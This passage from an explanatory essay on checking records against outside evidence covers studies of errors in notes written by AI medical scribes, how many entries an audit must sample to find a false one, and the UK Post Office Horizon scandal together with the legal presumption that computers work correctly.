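A quality unit could apply the same idea to AI-written drug documents by going through the regulations and looking for each requirement in the documents. A reviewer who does this will come to process validation even if the AI didn't mention it, while one who just reads the documents and asks whether they look right may never think of it.

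### Clinical notes compared with the visit

Comparing AI-written notes with recordings can reveal errors that the signing doctor would miss. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial AI scribes the same 142 medical visits, some recorded with actors as patients and some written for the study. The scribes produced 565 notes. Language models flagged possible conflicts between each note and its transcript. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 conflicts, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

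Several of the errors would be hard to detect from the note alone:

- A clinician remarked in a telephone consultation that no examination was possible, but the note had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.
- A clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. The note recorded that the patient had received the thumb splint.
- A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose.

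The first note records an event that never happened, so it is the closest parallel here to an invented entry in a batch record. One possible cause is that clinical notes usually have a section for examination findings, which a scribe may fill in the same way that the models in Usman's experiments filled required fields. Fox and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The scribes in the study had no access to patient records, which may have made some errors more likely. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a linked record might have supplied, reduces the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. To check the models, a physician among the authors reviewed 21 of the errors the models had kept and upheld 20, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the two clinicians accepted all 13.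 Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the result depends on the reviewer's instructions. They had originally instructed the models to refute a candidate if there was any defensible way to do so. For 115 of the notes, they had one of the models judge the same candidates again with a lenient instruction, which was to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction.

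| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on what counts as an error. Similarly, a statement that an authorised person has cleared a document is ambiguous unless the firm also specifies what that person had to check.

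The standard may also explain why studies disagree about omissions. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, a 2025 test of five scribes on simulated visits, found overall error rates between 16.7% and 46.1%. On each platform, about three quarters or more of the errors were omissions, compared with 23.1% in the study by Fox and colleagues. Omissions take more judgment to identify than wrong doses because reviewers have to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note. The strict panel accepted 32.2% of the candidate errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions.

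Clinicians also make mistakes, so some researchers have compared their notes directly with those written by AI. UW Medicine (2026) describes a study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The Hospitalist reports that the AI notes scored lower in every respect. For a back pain case, clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3. Five visits is a small sample, though, and the raters scored quality and didn't count errors. Clinicians who know they are in a study may also write better notes than they would on a busy day.

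The results look better when doctors rate their own notes. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and found no significant errors in over 80% of the 356 they rated, according to Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The notes weren't compared with recordings, so any errors the physicians missed weren't counted. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, adds that the physicians signed nearly 15% of the notes without changing a word. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, but the figure doesn't show how many the physicians had read carefully.

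Even a reviewer who checks a note against a recording can miss errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a July 2026 study, tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Those notes would match the recording for a reviewer who understood only the interpreter's English, so catching the errors would take a reviewer who also understood the patient.

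### How many entries to check

A large manufacturer can't compare every entry in its batch records with outside evidence, but an auditor can check a random sample. For example, she could compare a weight in the record with the one stored in the memory of the scales. Suppose a share *p* of the entries is false, and she spots a share *s* of the false entries she checks. Each check then has a probability of *ps* of exposing a false entry. The probability that *n* checks all fail to do so is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, so the probability that she finds at least one is:

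1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

If one entry in 1,000 is false (*p* = 0.1%), an auditor who recognizes every false entry she checks has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one in 100 entries. The table shows how many entries she must check for a 95% chance.

| Share of false entries spotted (*s*) | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 |
| 60%, close to the radiologists' average for missing words | 4,992 |
| 50%, close to the clinicians' average for omissions without flags | 5,990 |
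| 20%, the lowest of those three clinicians | 14,978 |

Dividing 3 by *ps* gives a quick approximation. The detection rates come from medical text and may differ considerably for weights and times in a factory. They also depend on what the auditor compares. If she reads only the batch record and the false weight is plausible, *s* is close to zero and no realistic number of checks will be enough.

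An audit that finds no false entries doesn't prove that every entry is true. If a perfect auditor finds no false entry in 2,995 checks, she has good evidence that fewer than one entry in 1,000 is false, but a set of a million entries could still contain hundreds of false ones.

The formula still works when false entries are clustered, as long as the auditor draws single entries at random from the whole set. It fails if she draws whole batch records, which is more convenient. Suppose a firm has 1,000 batch records with 100 entries each, and one dishonest shift invented all 100 entries in a single record. One entry in 1,000 is false, as before. An auditor who recognizes every false entry has a 95% chance of finding at least one if she checks 3,000 entries drawn at random. If she draws 30 whole batch records instead, she still reads 3,000 entries but has only a 3% chance of picking the bad record.

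Real errors seem to cluster somewhat. Fox and colleagues found an average of 1.1 errors per note, but 69% of the notes had none and one had 18. If the errors had fallen at random, only about a third of the notes would have had none. Much of this clustering comes from counting the same error more than once, though. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 separate errors. If those had fallen at random, about 63% of the notes would have had none, which is much closer to the 69% observed.

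Reviewers can consistently miss the same kinds of error, which is a more serious problem, and random selection doesn't solve it. An average detection rate of 60% could mean that an auditor has a 60% chance of spotting any false entry, or that she always spots six kinds of error out of ten and never spots the other four. In the second case, if all the false entries in a factory come from one fault, and that fault is equally likely to be any of the ten kinds, 4,992 checks give her about a 60% chance of finding one, rather than 95%. Extra checks by the same auditor would barely help. A second auditor with different training might help, and so might a different source of evidence, such as stock records showing how much of each ingredient is left.

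Random checks can also deter people from inventing entries, but only if the evidence survives until the auditor asks for it. If the scales erase their stored readings every month, a yearly audit won't deter anyone from making up a weight several months before it.

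## The Post Office Horizon records in court

Subpostmasters ran Britain's local post offices as self-employed contractors, and the Post Office gave each branch an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office often demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and in many cases it prosecuted. An auditor who doubts a weight in a factory's records can ask for the readings stored in the scales, but most subpostmasters had nothing similar to ask for when Horizon showed a shortfall.

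The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts the number of wrongful convictions in the hundreds, and Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts it at over 900. In 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed most of the convictions from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It applies to offences allegedly committed between 23 September 1996 and the end of 2018; the first Horizon pilot was in 1996. The Act doesn't cover prosecutions by the government's benefits department. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts these at about 100, and the department's reviews of them were still progressing slowly in July 2026.

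Much of the public evidence about the records comes from a civil case that Alan Bates and several hundred other subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the judge found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, but he didn't rule on individual branches or convictions. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal considered the cases of 42 people the Post Office had prosecuted and quashed the convictions of 39.

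### How a shortfall became a debt

Horizon replaced paper accounts in the branches from late 1999. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, built the system and ran it for the Post Office. A new version, Horizon Online, replaced it in 2010. The software recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have.

At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted what the branch held and compared it with Horizon's figure. Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) explains that she had to settle any shortfall before she could begin the next trading period. For example, if Horizon showed £20,000 and she counted £19,000, she had to pay the missing £1,000 at once or arrange to pay it later.

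Counting the cash checked the record against something outside the computer, but a mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong. The Post Office blamed shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime in the branch, and so treated them as debts.

The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money decided what evidence to collect. Some charges were for theft and others were for false accounting, which could start with a shortfall that the subpostmaster could neither explain nor afford to repay. If, to keep the branch open, she declared that the missing cash was there, she had made a false entry herself, which was much easier to prove than theft.

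### How £8,000 became £32,000

One fault takes its name from Dalmellington, the branch where it came to light in October 2015. It affected subpostmasters who also ran an outreach branch, a part-time post office in a place such as a village hall. They moved cash there from their main branch in pouches. Fraser describes how the fault worked:

1. Horizon automatically logged the subpostmaster out, but failed to close a small program that had started when she logged in. The program stayed on a list of unfinished tasks.
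2. She logged in again and recorded the delivery of a pouch containing £8,000.
3. Horizon checked the list, found the old program there and treated the delivery as unfinished. The delivery screen stayed open, with the Enter key still active.
4. Each time she pressed Enter, Horizon recorded the same delivery again and printed another receipt.

At Dalmellington, the subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times. The table shows the effect on a branch that started with no cash.

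| Times recorded | Cash according to Horizon | Cash in the branch | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | None |
| 2 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

One sentence in the appendix describes the £32,000 as cash leaving the main branch. Other passages refer to duplicate receipts of cash, which fits better, because overstating the cash that left a branch would make it appear to have a surplus. The Post Office's chief executive also mentioned a sum of £24,000 when she asked for an investigation in 2016.

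The accounts stayed orderly throughout. Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as two amounts that cancel out. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, explained that businesses adopted this method because checking that the columns balance is much cheaper than counting the stock in the warehouse. The check catches a mistake on one side of the books, but it misses a delivery recorded four times, because the four matching pairs still balance.

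A rule that each pouch can arrive only once would have caught the error, because every pouch was supposed to have its own number. Fujitsu later looked for past cases by searching for duplicate numbers. Horizon had such a check for some deliveries, but in 2010 the check searched for the pouch number under the wrong field name, so it never found an earlier delivery and accepted every pouch as new. That August, two counters in one branch each recorded the same £410 in coins.

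Fujitsu found 112 possible cases of the Dalmellington fault between 2010 and 2015. *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden*, by the two sides' computer experts, puts the number of affected branches at 88. In 108 of the cases, the Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected the accounts at the time. The Post Office later explained two of the other four as separate pouches with the same number, though it apparently didn't ask the subpostmasters concerned. Fraser concluded from the evidence that no subpostmaster had ultimately paid for a shortfall caused by this fault. The fault therefore shows how a false debt could arise, but it isn't an example of a wrongful conviction.

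Even so, neither company recognised the problem as a software fault for more than five years. The Post Office's own barrister pointed out that an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a subpostmaster accidentally recording a delivery twice. Fraser thought this helped the claimants, since it meant a software fault could look exactly like human error.

Other faults lasted longer. One sometimes recorded a transfer of cash within a branch twice, and Fraser found that it affected branches from 2000 to 2010. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in February 2006 that it "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, dating from 1999 to 2018, although several didn't affect branch accounts. Worden accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 faults had caused lasting discrepancies.

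Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the Post Office's confidence in the 2010 version was unjustified. He considered the version introduced in 2017 far more reliable.

### Entries from outside the branch

A subpostmaster didn't control everything that went into her accounts. The Post Office sent her corrections to accept and, from 2012, lottery sales figures that she couldn't reject. Fujitsu could also insert transactions without her acceptance, for instance to balance a discrepancy.

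Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of its remote access powers from the court until shortly before the trial. It may not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office, which had made misleading public statements as a result. The truth emerged only after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence.

Given this evidence, an investigator could no longer assume that every transaction in a branch's accounts came from somebody in the branch, or that the subpostmaster had agreed to it. The evidence does not prove that Fujitsu created shortfalls on purpose. In at least one case, its staff inserted a transaction to correct the effect of a software fault.

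Fujitsu also lacked adequate logs of how its staff used their most powerful access rights, and it seems to have corrected this only in about 2017. For earlier years, there is therefore no reliable way to list the changes staff made, or to show that they made none in a particular branch.

Fujitsu kept a more secure copy of the transactions in an audit store, which was supposed to prevent any change to data once it had arrived. Fraser considered this audit data by far the best evidence of what had happened in a branch. But the store could protect data only after it arrived, and in Horizon Online, transactions passed through several programs and a central database before a nightly transfer to the store. Fraser's list of control failures also includes gaps and duplicate entries in the store.

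### Who could see the evidence

Horizon didn't warn subpostmasters about its faults. To challenge a shortfall, they needed evidence that was mostly in the hands of the two companies.

| Evidence | Who held it | Who could obtain it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit data | Fujitsu | The Post Office, by request | Transactions and keystrokes in the branch |
| Management data | The Post Office | The Post Office | A less detailed and sometimes wrong account of the same events |
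| Error logs | Fujitsu | Fujitsu's staff, and the claimants once the civil case forced disclosure | Known faults and the branches that had reported them |
| Receipts, delivery slips and cash counts | The subpostmaster | The subpostmaster, while she still had access to the branch | Duplicate entries, and how much cash was there |

The Post Office often relied on its management data, even in serious disputes, and this led it to wrongly charge a subpostmaster at the Lepton branch. In October 2012, a customer there paid a telephone bill of £76.09. According to the management data, the subpostmaster then reversed the payment, so the Post Office charged him that amount. He paid, but he denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

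The Post Office's report on the incident puts the reversal at 10:37, before the payment at 10:42, so even a simple check of the order of events would have given reason for doubt. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and Fraser noted that the Post Office would otherwise have kept money it wasn't entitled to.

Fujitsu answered a certain number of audit data requests each year at no extra charge, then charged the Post Office hundreds of pounds for each further one, a small sum compared with a disputed £24,000. Some internal documents suggest that the charge discouraged the Post Office from requesting data. Fraser didn't accept cost as an excuse when a subpostmaster faced dismissal or prosecution.

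Audit data is most useful when the dispute is about what somebody did at the counter, as at Lepton. It would have been less conclusive at Dalmellington, where it would presumably have shown four deliveries. An investigator would still have had to notice that all four had the same pouch number, or compare their total with the amount that left the main branch.

The error logs could have helped narrow down where to look. Fujitsu kept incident reports and a separate list of known errors, with advice for its support staff. Fraser found these documents especially valuable because engineers had written them for colleagues, without a court case in mind. Some of them record that visiting engineers, or even the Post Office's own auditors, had seen a problem happen and ruled out user error.

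The logs contained false or misleading entries too. In December 2011, a Fujitsu engineer noted that a branch would have a shortage because Horizon hadn't recorded a transaction. Fujitsu closed the report with the root cause "General in Procedure", which doesn't indicate a software fault. Counting the closing codes would have underestimated the number of faults, and Fraser rejected a Fujitsu manager's statistics based on those codes.

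Even a well-funded group of claimants had trouble getting the logs. The Post Office and Fujitsu first played down their importance, and Fujitsu produced thousands of entries from the list of known errors only during or after the trial. About 5,000 of them arrived in September 2019, too late to be used as evidence. A subpostmaster defending herself alone in a criminal court would have had far less chance of finding the relevant entry.

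A subpostmaster's own papers could help her if she knew what to look for. In one of the faults that duplicated deliveries, Horizon printed two identical slips, and Fujitsu advised the Post Office to ask the subpostmaster whether she had both. But the slips also came from Horizon, so they showed what it had recorded, which might differ from what the pouch contained. A cash count didn't depend on Horizon, but a suspicious investigator could say that the person who counted the cash had taken some of it.

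Banks, the lottery company and other businesses that used post office counters had better independent evidence, because they kept their own records of the same transactions. The Post Office compared many of these records with Horizon's data, mostly by computer, but subpostmasters had no such access to them.

Lottery sales suggest how useful an outside source can be. The lottery terminals ran on a separate system, which for years did not send sales to Horizon automatically. In 2007, the Post Office issued corrections for lottery transactions worth about £22.8 million. In 2012, when it introduced an automatic transfer, the figure fell below £1 million. The transfer can't explain all of the improvement, because the total had already dropped to £4.5 million by 2011. But Fraser concluded that the change made up for a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with careless subpostmasters.

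Without outside evidence, disputes tended to end with one side's word against the other's. A subpostmaster called Mr Latif moved £2,000 between two terminals and found it had disappeared from the accounts. The Post Office had trusted him to train other subpostmasters, but it answered that this couldn't have happened if he had followed the correct steps. Fraser believed him. An extract from the High Court's earlier judgment in *Post Office Group Litigation* describes an "investigation" into another subpostmaster's losses that, on the evidence before the court, consisted only of Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

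### The presumption that the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the accused can show that it may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output has to prove that it was working.

The rule used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer's record as evidence of a fact only if there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the record inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly, or at least with no fault that affected the record. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing the section without a replacement. Parliament did so, and the present presumption has applied since 2000.

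The argument for the presumption is mainly practical. The Ministry of Justice says that computer evidence now appears in many prosecutions, including large numbers of driving cases. If prosecutors had to prove in every case that each device had worked, trials would take longer and cost more, even though the device would usually turn out to have worked. EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* suggests that reform could be one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation. The presumption can also help the accused. Section 69 applied to both sides, so a defendant whose alibi depended on a computer record had to meet its conditions too.

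The Law Commission had also reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from the data that people enter. Horizon is a strong counterexample. Worden similarly argued that a software fault would affect many branches often enough for the Post Office to notice it soon. Faults in fixed program code do tend to repeat, but some of Horizon's faults needed an unusual combination of events, such as a connection failing at a particular moment, and went unrecognised for years. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong and that reform is urgent.

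High overall reliability also doesn't establish what a court considering a shortfall needs to know, which is how likely a fault is compared with the other possible causes. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to have a Horizon fault cause a loss in her branch. Fraser rejected the comparison. Even if it were true, it would leave out how likely the other causes were.

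Suppose Horizon produces 100,000 sets of branch accounts. Software faults cause false shortfalls in 20 of them, and thefts cause real shortfalls in another 20. If there are no honest mistakes, Horizon's figures are right 99.98% of the time, but only half of the 40 shortfalls are due to theft. A court that relied on the 99.98% figure could easily convict an innocent person.

The strongest objection concerns access to evidence. The accused only has to raise a real doubt about the computer, but the best grounds for doubt at Horizon trials were in Fujitsu's error logs. A subpostmaster who didn't know about a particular fault could hardly explain why she needed the log entry that described it. The Post Office could then point to the lack of evidence of a fault. In 2015, it was still saying publicly that there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing.

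Bringing back section 69 might not solve this. The Post Office could have called a witness from Fujitsu to testify that Horizon was working, and the accused would still have needed the logs to challenge that testimony. PROBabLE Futures, an academic project on the use of AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the present presumption outdated. Courts now also see results from AI systems that estimate probabilities, including biometric tools, and showing that such a system was working properly doesn't establish whether a particular result is correct.

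A more selective rule could keep the presumption for routine cases but require anyone who relies on a disputed record to hand over the underlying data and relevant error logs. The burden would then fall on the party with access to that material. The accused would still have a lot of technical evidence to understand, so she would probably need an expert, and someone would have to pay for one.

### The 2025 call for evidence

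The government ran a call for evidence on the presumption from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It asked how easily an accused person can challenge the presumption in practice, and what safeguards would be workable. The Ministry of Justice proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI and other algorithms. Its examples include accounting systems like Horizon and automated fraud detection. The reform would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from mobile phones.

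This distinction would keep a change in the law from affecting every case that involves a text message, but some of the examples are hard to justify. A breathalyser calculates a number from a measurement rather than simply recording one, and a fault could make that number wrong. Photographs aren't always simple recordings either, as the Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated image shows. A test based on whether a software fault could make the record wrong about the disputed fact might work better than a list of devices, though lawyers would probably argue over how to apply it.

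Solicitors Journal refers to revelations in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a fault in its own IT system, which had caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

In late 2026, more than a year and a half after the call for evidence closed, the presumption remained in force, and the government still said on its page that a summary of the responses would follow "in due course".
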